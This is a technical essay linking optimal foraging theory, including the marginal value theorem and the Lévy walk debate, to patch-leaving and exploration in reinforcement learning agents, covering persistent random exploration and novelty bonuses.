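In the 50-step example with γ at 0.99, *L* is worth about 34 times the first step's reward in a fresh patch. Delaying *L* by one step reduces its value by 1%, or about 0.34 times that reward, so the agent should leave when the yield has fallen to 34% of a fresh patch's, compared with the theorem's threshold of 42%.

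| Discount factor γ | Yield on leaving, compared with a fresh patch | Best stay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the theorem) | 42% | 86 |
| 0.997 | 40% | 92 |
| 0.995 | 38% | 96 |
| 0.99 | 34% | 109 |

For γ between 0.99 and 0.995, each increase of 0.001 shortens the calculated best stay by about 2.5 steps. Among the 12 trained agents, the same increase reduced overstaying by about 2.8 steps, with a standard error of 1.0. The agreement is close given that the calculation uses a round number for the journey, but three agents per setting are too few to estimate the slope precisely.

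Wispinski's group made a fuller comparison. For each discount factor, they simulated both leaving now and staying one more step, followed the consequences for 5,000 steps, and found the length of stay at which the two choices were worth the same. By this discounted standard, the agents' average overstay was 0.9 steps rather than 15.8, which was not significantly different from zero.

That average combines errors in both directions. Even after the correction, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too soon at 12 metres. At 10 metres there was no significant difference. Discounting therefore explains why the agents generally left late, but they also adjusted too little to distance. They may have partly settled on a compromise that suited the typical training episode.

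The experiment also doesn't establish what rule the agents used. In one agent that the researchers examined closely, the activity of some memory units rose during each visit, and faster on visits that ended early. When patches were farther apart, the activity had to rise by a larger amount before the agent left. Neurons in foraging monkeys show a similar pattern, though how fast their activity rises also changes with distance. Wispinski and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could produce such behaviour.

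The agent may not have averaged its rewards. Its sensors could measure the distance to the other patch and the colour of the current one, so it might have learned which shade of grey to leave at for each distance. Cuthill's group distinguished between such rules in starlings by making the journeys unpredictable, and the same change would work here.

### Whether a world model makes the difference

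Fonseca and colleagues argue that leaving patches well depends on being able to anticipate. They compared three algorithms in a two-dimensional world with two patches, separated by a gap of 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares depending on the map. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards, and improves its policy on sequences the model generates. The other two algorithms are model-free. PPO adjusts its policy using its latest attempts, and R2D2 learns the values of actions from stored experience. They trained each algorithm three times, for 1.5 million steps per run.

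R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the tests. For DreamerV2 and PPO, they ran the policy with the highest training return 25 times on every map. DreamerV2's average stay was close to the length the theorem predicts on all four maps, though it tended to overstay on at least three of them. PPO stayed far too long and took roundabout routes between the patches. It stayed longest on the map with the smallest gap between patches, where the theorem predicts the shortest visit.

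Discounting cannot easily explain PPO's error. The optimal stay in a patch on these maps is about 24 to 40 steps, and travel between patches is so short that even a discount factor of 0.99 would lengthen that stay by only one to four steps. PPO had learned a poor policy, which Fonseca's group attributes to the lack of a world model.

Wispinski's agents are strong evidence against that explanation as a general one, because they were also model-free and came close to the discounted optimum, though after 80 times as many training steps. The two environments differ in many ways, but the result shows that a model-free agent can learn to leave at about the right time. A world model may instead let an agent learn from less experience. DreamerV2 generates many imagined visits from each real one, which would help a great deal in a short training run.

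PPO was also a weak baseline. The researchers tuned none of the algorithms and set PPO's entropy bonus to zero. This bonus rewards a policy for varying its actions, so that it tries alternatives before settling on a habit. An agent needs to try leaving at different times to discover which is best. But PPO's meandering suggests that it had not settled on much, in which case longer training might have helped more than an entropy bonus. The paper doesn't test either change.

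Three training runs give little evidence of how much the outcome would vary if someone trained the agent again. The 25 test episodes do not add any, because they only measure how much one stored policy varies from episode to episode. DreamerV2 was also the only model-based algorithm, so its success could be due to any of the other ways in which it differs from PPO.

Fonseca and colleagues also turned DreamerV2's imagined sequences back into pictures, which reproduced the darkening of a patch and the layout of the map. The agent had therefore learned how patches run out, but its departures may not have depended on those predictions. A more direct test would vary only how far DreamerV2 imagines ahead during training. Its horizon was 15 steps, enough to cross even the widest gap and collect several rewards on the other side. If the agent relies on anticipation, it should do worse when the horizon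 is too short to reach the next patch.

Matching the theorem is poor evidence of planning, since a forager can follow it using only a running average of its rewards. Slowly refilling patches like those Zeraati's group analysed would be a better test, because an agent that tracks the state of its world can collect more reward there than any agent with a fixed threshold for leaving.

### Frequent rewards in a sparse world

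In both experiments, the agents received some reward on every step inside a patch and saw the patch change colour as it emptied. The experiments therefore tested agents in sparse environments but not with sparse rewards.

A small change to Wispinski's field would separate the two. The trainer could add up everything an agent collects and give the total as a single reward on the last of the 3,600 steps. The patches, distances and total available would stay the same, but the reward signal would be as sparse as possible.

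This change would remove one cause of overstaying. With a single reward at a fixed time, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so collecting early has no advantage. The policy that collects the most in the time available would have the highest return, and over a long episode that policy is close to the theorem's. The same holds if the trainer sets γ to 1, as is usual for language models, so there is no reason to expect discounting to make those models overstay.

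But that policy would be much harder to learn. At the pace of Wispinski's agents, an episode contains about 20 departures, and the agent would have to work out from the episode's total alone which came too early and which too late. Timing one departure slightly better barely changes that total, because the long-run rate is nearly flat around its maximum. The theorem would still describe the best policy, but these experiments give little evidence about whether training would find it.

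## How to search for sparse targets that cannot be seen

Charnov's forager always reaches another patch after an average journey, and Wispinski's agents could measure the distance to the next one, so neither had to search for patches. Many animals do have to search, because they can detect food only at close range and don't know where to find more. The best-known theory of how they should move is that they should follow a Lévy walk, a random walk with many short steps and a few very long ones. Physicists argued in 1999 that one particular Lévy walk is the most efficient when targets are sparse, and ecologists have reported Lévy walks in animals from jellyfish to albatrosses. Other researchers have disputed both the mathematics and the data.

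### Step lengths and old ground

The forager in these models picks a random direction, walks straight for some distance *l*, and then picks again. In a Lévy walk, the probability of a step of length *l* is proportional to

l^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3

for all steps above some shortest length. As μ approaches 1, the steps become so long that the forager in effect walks in a straight line, which physicists call ballistic motion. At μ = 3 and above, very long steps are so rare that the path spreads out like Brownian motion, the jitter of a pollen grain in water. Many papers use α = μ − 1 instead, so their α = 1 is μ = 2 here. Zaburdaev, Denisov and Klafter (2014), in *Lévy walks*, also distinguish the Lévy walk from the Lévy flight, in which the walker covers any distance instantly. Real foragers need more time for longer steps, so the walk is the better model, though many ecologists call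 it a flight.

The chance that a step is more than *k* times the shortest length is k^(1−μ).

| μ | Steps over 10 times the shortest | Steps over 100 times the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% |

At μ = 2, long steps are just rare enough to offset their length, so the forager covers as much total distance in steps of 1 to 10 units as in steps of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000.

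Long steps are useful because a forager taking short ones keeps returning to ground it has already searched. After 10,000 random moves of one square each on a large grid, a forager is typically only about 100 squares from where it started. It has visited roughly 3,000 different squares, so about seven moves in ten took it to a square it had already checked. A forager walking in a straight line would have checked 10,000 new squares. This reasoning implies that a forager should never turn, so the theory has to explain what it could gain by turning.

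### Why revisits favour μ = 2

In *Optimizing the success of random searches* (1999), Viswanathan, Buldyrev and colleagues modelled a forager that heads straight for any target within its detection radius. Otherwise it follows a Lévy walk, looking for targets all along the way and breaking off its step when it detects one. Its efficiency is the number of targets it finds per unit of distance. If a target vanishes once found, straight-line motion is best. If the target remains and the forager can revisit it at once, they concluded that the best step-length exponent is μ = 2, provided the targets are sparse.

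The mathematics is clearest on a line. Suppose the targets lie a distance λ apart and the forager starts at a distance *x* from the nearer of the two on either side of it. The average number of steps it takes to reach one of them is proportional to

[x(λ − x)]^((μ−1)/2)

with distances measured in units of the shortest step. If the last target has vanished, *x* is usually a large fraction of λ, and the number of steps grows as λ^(μ−1). If the last target is still there beside the forager, *x* is small, and the number grows only as λ^((μ−1)/2).

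The average step length also depends on μ. Because the forager stops at targets, no step is longer than about λ. The average therefore grows as λ^(2−μ) when μ is below 2 and hardly grows when μ is above 2. The distance the forager walks per target is the number of steps multiplied by their average length. The table shows this distance for λ = 10,000, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

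| μ | Distance per target if targets vanish | Distance per target if they remain |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

If targets vanish once found, exponents below 2 perform the same except for an omitted factor of 1/(2 − μ), which favours the straightest walk. If targets remain, μ = 2 is about ten times better than 1.5 or 2.5, because with a smaller exponent the first step too often carries the forager far from the target beside it, and with a larger one the forager wastes time backtracking.

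Nearly all of this advantage comes from finding the same target again. In *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries*, Caramês, Matos and colleagues (2022) put the chance that a forager on a line reaches the farther target first at roughly (x/λ)^((μ−1)/2) when *x* is small. With μ = 2, λ = 10,000 and *x* = 1, that chance is one in a hundred, so the forager returns to the target it has just left about 99 times in 100. It leaves the target only because the model's rules make it restart a short distance away. Under Charnov's model it would never leave, since the target's yield doesn't fall.

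### The dispute over two and three dimensions

A forager that detects targets as it moves along a line cannot pass one without finding it, but on a plane it can go around. In 2020 Nicolas Levernier and colleagues showed that this difference undermines the 1999 calculation. In two or more dimensions, the capture rate is proportional to the density of targets for every value of μ, so no exponent gains a larger relative advantage as targets get sparser. Tuning μ brings only a bounded gain, and the best value depends on details such as the detection radius, the scale of the steps, and how far from its last target the forager restarts.

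A rough argument shows why. On a plane, a forager with μ below 3 has some chance of leaving its last target and never returning, and that chance does not shrink as the other targets get farther away. A forager that leaves must then find a new target, which takes a distance inversely proportional to the target density. On a line, the chance of getting away shrinks as the gap between targets grows, which is why μ = 2 had a growing advantage there.

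Several authors of the 1999 paper responded in a published comment. Buldyrev, Raposo and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on “Inverse Square Lévy Walks are not Optimal Search Strategies for d ≥ 2”*, accepted that the capture rate is proportional to density. They rejected the conclusion that the gain from tuning μ must be marginal. In their simulations, which contained a million targets, the gain at μ = 2 kept growing as they moved the restart point closer to the edge of the last target's detection zone. If δ is the remaining gap divided by the detection radius, and the scale of the steps is about as small as the gap, they expect the capture rate to be proportional to

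δ^(−(μ−1)/2) for μ below 2, and δ^(−(3−μ)/2) for μ above 2

At μ = 2 this is 1/√δ. So μ = 2 is better than straight-line or Brownian motion by a factor of about 10 when the gap is a hundredth of the detection radius, and about 1,000 when it is a millionth.

The two groups' results are compatible. Levernier's group held the restart distance fixed and made the targets sparser, and the gain then has an upper bound. Buldyrev's group moved the restart point towards the target, which raises that bound without limit. In this formula, the density of targets does not affect the size of the advantage, although the theory became famous as an account of searching for sparse targets. μ = 2 is so much better because the search restarts right beside a target that is still there.

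In their published reply, Levernier's group listed three conditions under which μ = 2 is the best exponent in two or more dimensions. The target must reappear immediately in the same place, the forager must restart infinitely close to the target's edge, and the forager's typical step must be infinitely smaller than the target. The edge then looks flat to the forager, so the problem becomes one-dimensional again. They called this limit artificial because a forager that could choose its restart point would stay at the edge and capture the same target repeatedly. They knew of no experimental system in which anyone had verified the conditions.

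Caramês's group has since analysed this limit more rigorously. They replaced the scattered targets with two rings, or two spherical shells in three dimensions. The forager starts just outside the inner ring, which represents its last target, and walks until it hits either that ring or the outer one, which represents all the other targets. As the scale of the steps, the gap and the density shrink to zero in that order, the best exponent approaches 2. Caramês and colleagues describe this as the strongest formal support so far for the optimality of μ = 2. But Levernier's group had already accepted that μ = 2 is optimal in this limit, and the proof gives no reason to think that real foragers come close to the limit. The rings also simplify the problem considerably, since a forager cannot miss a ring that surrounds it the way it can miss a scattered target.

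### Targets of unknown size

Another argument for μ = 2 does not depend on revisits. *Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes* (Guinard and Korman, 2020) studies a searcher that can detect targets only when it stops between steps, as some animals do. The searcher starts at a random point in a finite area *n* and looks for a single target of diameter *D*, with lengths measured in units of its detection range.

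No strategy can find the target in much less time than *n*/*D*, even with unlimited memory. Roughly *n*/*D*² discs, each about *D* from its neighbours, cover the area. The target is equally likely to be in any of them, so the searcher often has to visit half of them before finding it. It must travel at least *D* to reach each new disc, so the total is roughly *n*/*D*² × *D*, or *n*/*D*.

Guinard and Korman proved that a searcher with μ = 2 comes within a factor of about (log *n*)³ of this limit, whatever the size of the target. A searcher with any other exponent is much slower for some sizes. If μ is below 2, the steps are so long that the searcher stops too rarely to catch small targets. If μ is above 2, it takes too long to travel between the distant places where a large target might be. A searcher that knew the size of its target could do well with steps of one suitable length, but without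 that knowledge it is better off dividing its travel evenly among steps of all lengths.

The theorem describes how search times grow as the area gets larger. It guarantees little for a small area, since (log *n*)³ is about 1,500 when *n* is 90,000. In simulations at that size, however, the μ = 2 searcher found round targets in a time close to 2*n*/(*D* + 1). The assumption about detection matters more, because when Guinard and Korman let the simulated searchers detect targets perfectly while moving, nearly straight motion was fastest for targets of every size.

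In three dimensions, the target's shape matters too. *Intermittent Cauchy walks enable optimal 3D search across target shapes and sizes* (Stromieri, Natale and Korman, 2026) shows that searchers with μ below 2 are slow to find small balls, and thin discs or lines of any size. Those with μ above 2 are slow to find large balls and large discs. A searcher with μ = 2 is near-optimal for all these targets, again assuming it detects nothing while moving.

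The best exponent can also depend on what ends the search. Zhao, Jurdak and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Lévy-flight foraging in a finite landscape*, simulated foragers that had to find as many different targets as possible per unit of distance. With a fixed number of steps, the best μ ranged from about 1 for a few steps to 3 for very many. Long steps find new targets quickly at first, but as fewer undiscovered targets remain, each step still covers a lot of distance. With a fixed total distance, straight-line motion was always best. Most simulated agents move at a limited speed through episodes of fixed length, so their total distance is close to fixed.

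### What animal tracks show

Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues (1996) made Lévy walks famous in ecology with *Levy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses*. They used loggers on the birds' legs to record when they were wet, and counted each dry period as a flight. The lengths of these periods seemed to follow a power law with an exponent near 2.

Eleven years later, several of the same researchers joined a reanalysis that overturned the result. *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 2007) found no Lévy pattern in newer, more detailed albatross data. The longest supposed flights in the original data were periods when the birds were on land with dry legs. Earlier researchers had often identified a power law by checking whether the points on a logarithmic plot fell on a straight line. Edwards's group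 instead calculated how probable the data were under competing distributions, and by this test the older bumblebee and deer data gave no evidence of Lévy walks either.

Later studies of marine predators used far more data and better statistics. In 2010 Nicolas Humphries, David Sims and colleagues reported Lévy patterns in the tracks of 14 species of open-ocean fish, including sharks and tuna. The patterns were more common where prey was sparse, and Brownian motion was more common where it was abundant. This fits the idea that scarcity favours long steps, but it doesn't show that the fish followed a Lévy rule. Bhandari, Yazidi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary foraging in grids*, point out that Lévy-like paths may also arise from the way a forager interacts with a structured environment. For example, a shark that swam straight from shoal to shoal would take steps of very different lengths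 if the gaps between shoals varied enough.

The measured exponents do not cluster tightly around 2 either. Zhao and colleagues list values of about 2.4 for bigeye tuna and 1.59 for people, and a range from 1.18 to 2.9 among individual jellyfish. That range covers almost every possible Lévy walk, so it gives little support to a theory that predicts 2. In 2015 Graham Pyke, an early contributor to optimal foraging theory, called on ecologists to abandon the Lévy foraging hypothesis. The tracks are reasonable evidence that many animals mix short and long movements, and that the mixture changes with the abundance of food, but they are weak evidence that natural selection has tuned an exponent.

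### What learning and evolution arrive at

All of these arguments compare Lévy walks mainly with one another. Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned*, trained reinforcement learning agents on the 1999 model and let them find their own distribution of step lengths. An agent knew only how many units it had walked since its last turn. After each unit, it could continue or turn in a random direction. If t(n) is its probability of turning after *n* units, the probability of a step of exactly *N* units is

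P(N) = [1 − t(1)] × [1 − t(2)] × … × [1 − t(N−1)] × t(N)

With suitable turning probabilities, an agent can produce any distribution of step lengths, including that of a Lévy walk. Agents trained to imitate Lévy walks did so almost perfectly, so the set-up didn't prevent agents from learning one.

The simulated world was a square 100 units wide, with 100 targets and a detection radius of 0.5. Each time the agent found a target, it received a reward of 1 and restarted at a fixed distance from the target's centre. For each restart distance, the researchers trained ten agents and compared the best of them with the best Lévy walk and the best two-scale walk, in which steps have two typical lengths, one short and one long. With a restart distance of 0.6, the best agent was 1.02 times as efficient as the best two-scale walk, and the best Lévy walk was 0.85 times as efficient as that two-scale walk.

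The exponent of that Lévy walk was 1.64, not 2. This is consistent with the theory, because the argument for μ = 2 requires steps no longer than the gap between the restart point and the detection zone. That gap was 0.1 units, and the agent's shortest step was 1 unit. A restart distance of 0.6 is therefore well outside the limit in which μ = 2 is optimal, although it looks close to the case of immediate revisits.

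The best two-scale walk at this restart distance resembles an extreme form of patch foraging, in which the forager searches closely around its last target for a while and then leaves for good. About 96% of its steps had a typical length below one unit, which in practice meant taking the shortest step available. The rest averaged about 13,000 units, or 130 times the width of the world, so the forager walked in a straight line until it found something. At restart distances between 1 and 10, the trained agents also became much more likely to turn after walking exactly the restart distance. An agent that had headed back towards its last target and narrowly missed it would be close to the target at that point and have a good chance of finding it after a turn.

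The best agent's advantage over the two-scale walk was small, but it beat both kinds of walk at all but one of the restart distances tested. This is better evidence about which walks are efficient than about whether training on rare rewards will discover them, because the agents did not have to discover long runs. They started with a 1% chance of turning after each unit, so their average run was already 100 units, about how far a straight walker in this world travels between targets. For runs much longer than that, their turning probabilities hardly changed from the starting value, because the agents rarely made such long runs during training.

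Bhandari's group used simulated evolution instead of learning and found a broadly similar pattern. Each agent inherited a list of 30 step lengths and similar lists of speeds and turning angles, and drew from them at random. The agents foraged on grids where food did not grow back. Selection favoured those that covered new ground and gathered energy while spending little of it. After 1,500 generations, the step-length lists consisted mostly of short steps, with a few much longer ones.

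Bhandari and colleagues then compared the evolved paths with a Lévy walk and with a model of intermittent search, which alternates between local wandering and straight relocation. Intermittent search fitted better in all 30 cases (five evolutionary runs in each of six environments). The Lévy model also fitted well, accounting for between 92% and 98% of the variation on average, compared with more than 99% for intermittent search. The better fit does not show that intermittent search gathers more food. The inherited lists may also have favoured intermittent search, because a list of 30 entries cannot make any step rarer than one in 30 and so can only roughly reproduce the rare long steps of a Lévy walk.

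At about half of their decisions, these agents could head for the nearest food within a window extending 60 squares in each direction. In the uniform landscape of the main runs, with food on 15% of the squares, a full window would have contained roughly 2,200 items at the start. Intermittent search remained the better fit in single runs at much lower densities. It was also the better fit when the researchers switched off the cue to the nearest food for agents that had already evolved, though they did not test evolution without it. The study is therefore better evidence about foraging where food runs out than about finding rare targets without any information.

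### Foragers with memory and senses

In the original model, the forager turns at random because it cannot remember where it has been. Muñoz-Gil's agents know only how far they have walked since their last turn. If they always acted the same way in the same situation, every step would be the same length, so they need chance to vary the length. An agent with a map can sweep the area in parallel lines and check every place once. If it also detects targets as it moves, it takes about *n*/(2(*D* + 2)) units of time on average to find a round target in Guinard and Korman's setting. This is four to six times faster than the μ = 2 searcher in their simulations.

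A forager that remembers where it last found a target also doesn't need a random walk that keeps it nearby, because it can return when the expected yield justifies the journey, as in the marginal value theorem. Senses further reduce the need for randomness, because a smell, a slope or a change of colour can indicate which direction is more promising. A language model looking for a bug can keep a list of the files it has opened and search all of them for a phrase, so it has little reason to open files at random.

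The theory's predictions for trained agents are therefore mostly qualitative. Where targets are sparse and invisible, an agent should make long runs away from searched ground instead of turning at every step. Some exploration algorithms use the Lévy walk for this purpose, but the theory does not predict a particular exponent that a capable agent should learn. Finding a power law in such an agent's path would not show that it had learned a Lévy walk, because the layout of its environment could produce the same pattern. Training agents with and without memory in the same field of hidden targets would be a more informative test. If randomness in a forager's path substitutes for memory, the agents with memory should turn less randomly and search more systematically.

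## Where exploration comes from in sparse-reward training

Lévy walks and alternative models describe how a forager moves once it has started to search. Often, though, it already knows a place with food and must first decide whether to search. Suppose a known patch yields 0.6 units of food a day, and an untried one always yields 1 or always yields 0, with equal odds. With one day left, the forager should stay, because the new patch yields only 0.5 on average. With two days left, it should try the new patch, because doing so yields 1.3 on average, against 1.2 for staying. Half the time it gets 1 on both days, and half the time it gets nothing on the first day and returns to the known patch for 0.6 on the second.

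The trial loses the same 0.1 in either case. Later use of the discovery makes up for this loss, so exploration is worth more when more time remains. An agent trained on sparse rewards has a harder problem, because at the start it has not found any patch that yields reward, and its reward does not change as it gets closer to one.

### What a forager gains by trying something new

With *n* days left, trying the new patch and going back if it is empty yields 0.2*n* − 0.3 more units than staying. Small changes to the example shift the break-even point substantially.

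| Situation | Fewest days left for a trial to pay |
|---|---|
| Even odds that the new patch is good | 2 |
| Even odds, and a day's travel each way | 8 |
| One chance in ten that it is good, no travel | 14 |
| Even odds, but no way back to the known patch | Never |

The second and third rows describe sparser environments, where the forager needs more time left for exploring to be worthwhile. If the forager discounts future food instead of facing a fixed deadline, the trial in the first row is worthwhile whenever the discount factor γ is above one third, as it is for almost any trained agent.

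According to Averbeck (2015, *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*), an untried option has extra value because it might turn out better than the known one, enough time remains to use it, and the chooser can switch back if it is worse. In one of the paper's examples, one option has paid on three of six tries and another is untried, so the best estimate of each option's payoff rate is 50%. The untried one is still worth more, because its true rate could easily be 80% or 90%, and the chooser will keep it only if it is good.

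Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor tested this kind of reasoning on great tits in 1978. The birds could hop on either of two perches, which gave food with different probabilities, and the better perch changed at random between sessions. The researchers' model divided each session into a sampling phase, in which the bird tries both perches equally, and an exploitation phase, in which it uses only the better one. The best time to switch depends on the difference between the perches and the length of the session. As predicted, the birds settled on one perch sooner when the difference was larger.

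Kamil (1983), in *Optimal Foraging Theory and the Psychology of Learning*, gives reasons to be cautious about this result. The close numerical fit depended on parameters that the researchers estimated afterwards, and on counting a bird as settled once it made at least 90% of its remaining hops on one perch. Psychologists already knew that animals take longer to learn which of two options is better when the options are similar, whether or not they are sampling optimally. At least some of the tits also shifted gradually, whereas the model predicts a sudden switch. The experiment varied the difference in payoff, so it provides little evidence about the horizon.

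Research with people gives more direct evidence about the effect of horizon length. In *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, participants playing a game called Maggie's Farm chose the best-looking option less often in long-horizon trials than in short-horizon ones, and chose the unfamiliar option more often. They also chose the low-value option more often, which may reflect more random choice as well as a search for information.

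The best way for a forager to learn depends on what it doesn't know. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, modelled a forager that knows what rich and poor patches yield but not what fraction of patches are rich. Each visit gives it at most one observation of that fraction, however long it stays. If 40% of patches are rich, the typical error in its estimate is still 10 percentage points after 24 visits. A forager that values this knowledge therefore leaves rich patches early at first, then stays longer as its uncertainty shrinks. If all patches are alike and only their common yield is unknown, however, a forager that values information stays longer than one that maximises intake.

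Better knowledge can also add little to intake. In the same model, different initial beliefs about the yield produced up to a 21-fold difference in error after one patch but changed long-run intake by at most 4.4%.

### Why a long run of zeros teaches nothing

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, has roots in foraging theory. In his 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Christopher Watkins started from the way behavioural ecologists calculate optimal policies for animals and asked how the animals might learn such policies from experience. The method keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. If these estimates start at zero, they all stay at zero until the agent receives a reward, and until then it has no basis for choosing one action over another.

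Methods that adjust the policy directly have the same difficulty. In their simplest form, they change the probability of the actions in an attempt by an amount proportional to

G − b

where *G* is the attempt's return and *b* is a baseline, usually the average return of similar attempts. An attempt that does better than average makes its actions more likely. If every attempt scores zero, *G* and *b* are both zero and the policy doesn't change, however close some of the attempts came to success.

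The agent must therefore reach its first reward by chance, and independent random actions rarely take it far. Suppose it has to walk ten steps in one direction and chooses at random among four directions at every step. The chance of ten correct choices in a row is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. The chance is usually lower under the epsilon-greedy rule. If the action the agent currently rates highest is wrong and it picks at random 10% of the time, each step has a 2.5% chance of being correct, and the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about one in 10^16.

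Even with frequent rewards, finding a good rule can be harder than following one. Kilpatrick and El Hady compared several agents with an ideal forager that could tell rich patches from poor ones on arrival. The best rule based only on the number of items found and the time since the last find achieved about 95% of the ideal forager's intake. An agent that had to learn a rule from its rewards achieved 74% to 80%. Kilpatrick and El Hady attribute this shortfall to the search for a rule, since much better rules of the same simple kind existed.

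### Random actions that persist

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, argue that the main fault of epsilon-greedy is its lack of persistence. Their alternative differs only in that an exploring agent repeats its randomly chosen action for *n* steps, where the probability of *n* is proportional to n^(−2). They took this distribution from the Lévy models of foraging.

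About 61% of these runs last a single step, 6% last ten steps or more, and 0.6% last a hundred or more. With four actions, a new exploratory run therefore has about a 1.6% chance, or one in 63, of taking the agent at least ten steps in a given direction. The method makes long, straight excursions common while still allowing every sequence of actions.

Designers choose a heavy-tailed distribution because they don't know how long a run the task requires. This reasoning is closer to Guinard and Korman's argument about targets of unknown size than to the disputed argument about revisits. Dabney and colleagues compared distributions on a simple chain of states and on six Atari video games. Very short runs seldom reached distant rewards, and an exponent close to 1 produced runs so long that the agent hardly used what it had learned. Intermediate exponents did best, but the best value can vary between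 tasks, so the results don't establish 2 as the best exponent.

The persistent version learned much better than ordinary epsilon-greedy on four small problems with sparse rewards, including a 23-by-23 grid with one rewarded square. The larger test used 57 Atari games and R2D2, the algorithm that failed to learn in Fonseca's patch experiment. The table below gives scores after 30 billion frames of play, relative to a human score of 1. The last column measures how far the agent falls short of humans on average, so lower is better.

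| R2D2 with | Median score | Mean score | Shortfall against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual exploration | 16.44 | 39.55 | 0.102 |
| A novelty bonus | 11.14 | 42.17 | 0.151 |
| Persistent random actions | 17.77 | 40.16 | 0.077 |

Persistence reduced the agent's shortfall relative to humans by about a quarter without lowering its median score. The novelty bonus often did better on the games where rewards are hardest to find, but it hurt performance on the others enough to leave the agent further behind humans overall. Persistence helped less with a second algorithm, Rainbow, raising the median score only from 2.26 with ordinary epsilon-greedy to 2.30.

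Repeating an action helps only if it keeps having roughly the same effect. "Right" moves an agent right from most squares of an open grid, but repeating it in a maze that turns every few steps mostly runs the agent into walls. Dabney and colleagues also expect the method to do badly in a grid with many mines that end the episode, because a long blind run will probably hit one. A language model that repeats one word for ten steps produces nonsense, so the equivalent would have to be sticking with a plan, such as following one hypothesis about a bug through several files.

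Lee, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks at once, such as reaching, pushing and opening a door. When the arm explores in one task, their method, MT-Lévy, can replace the random action with one from the policy for a related task in which the arm already succeeds fairly often. The arm repeats that action for a random length of time. An arm that has learned to reach for objects therefore also gets its hand near the object in a pushing task, which random actions would seldom achieve.

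Over three training runs on a benchmark of these ten tasks, MT-Lévy finished nearly 10 percentage points above the same learning algorithm without the added exploration. The researchers also removed each component in turn in the sparse-reward version, where the arm gets a point only for completing a task. Performance fell most when borrowed actions lasted only one step.

The method's name slightly overstates its resemblance to a Lévy walk. Until the first success in a task, the method draws the durations of its exploratory runs from a distribution whose tail corresponds to μ = 3, the boundary of the Lévy range, and about 3% of these runs last ten steps or more. The tail gets thinner as success becomes more common. Once the success rate in a task passes 10%, the method stops the added exploration completely, on the reasoning that more of it would mostly interfere with learning.

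Neither method shows that agents trained on sparse rewards learn to move like foraging animals, since designers programmed the long runs by hand. The term "sparse rewards" can also mislead. In *Lévy Flight Foraging Hypothesis-based Autonomous Memoryless Search Under Sparse Rewards*, Papachristos and Alexis (2018) simulated a robot that follows a preset Lévy search among widely separated targets. The targets are sparse in the ecologist's sense, but the robot does not learn.

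### Paying for novelty

An exploration bonus deals with the missing signal by adding another one. The agent trains on

task reward + β × bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. In a simple version, the bonus for reaching a state is 1/√N, with *N* the number of visits so far. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent now has something to learn from before it finds any task reward, and because the bonus enters its value estimates, it can plan a long route to a room it has seldom visited. Random actions, even persistent ones, don't give it that ability.

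Counting how often an agent has seen each image fails when it almost never sees the same image twice. Designers can instead estimate how familiar an image is, or train a second network to predict what the agent will observe next and give the agent a bonus equal to the prediction error. As a corridor becomes familiar, the network predicts it more accurately, so the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on.

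The scheme fails where the prediction error can't shrink. Suppose a screen in the maze shows black or white at random on every step. The best prediction is an even mixture, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time. The agent therefore collects 25 points of bonus for every hundred steps it spends in front of the screen, while the bonus for every corridor in the maze keeps shrinking. It may stay at the screen indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. When Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze in 2018, it drastically slowed agents that were learning from prediction error.

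A forager that explores for later benefit would ignore the screen, because knowing the last colour doesn't improve any future choice. The bonus rewards surprise, which is only a stand-in for useful information. Kilpatrick and El Hady's information-seeker avoids this trap. Its extra reward for leaving a patch equals how much it expects the next observation to reduce its uncertainty about a fixed property of the environment. This measure would soon fall towards zero for the screen, because the agent quickly learns that black and white are equally likely. The agent could still waste time learning useless facts, such as the exact arrangement of cracks in a wall.

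Burda's group also developed a different remedy, random network distillation, which supplied the novelty bonus in the Atari comparison above. A network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, a second network learns to reproduce them, and the second network's error sets the bonus. The numbers depend only on the current observation, so randomness in what comes next no longer causes an error. But an agent could still earn a bonus by watching a screen that kept showing pictures unlike any before.

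Bonuses also change the agent's objective, which probably explains part of why they hurt performance on easier games. If β is large, a policy that visits unfamiliar rooms can earn more total reward than one that does the task. Dabney and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Adrien Ali Taïga's group, in which several bonus methods performed similarly on the hard games and clearly worse than epsilon-greedy on the rest.

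### Language models that pass or fail

Language models start from a much better position than an agent in an empty grid because their earlier training on human text already makes sensible attempts likely. On many tasks they soon reach a first success, but exploration is still difficult on tasks they almost never solve.

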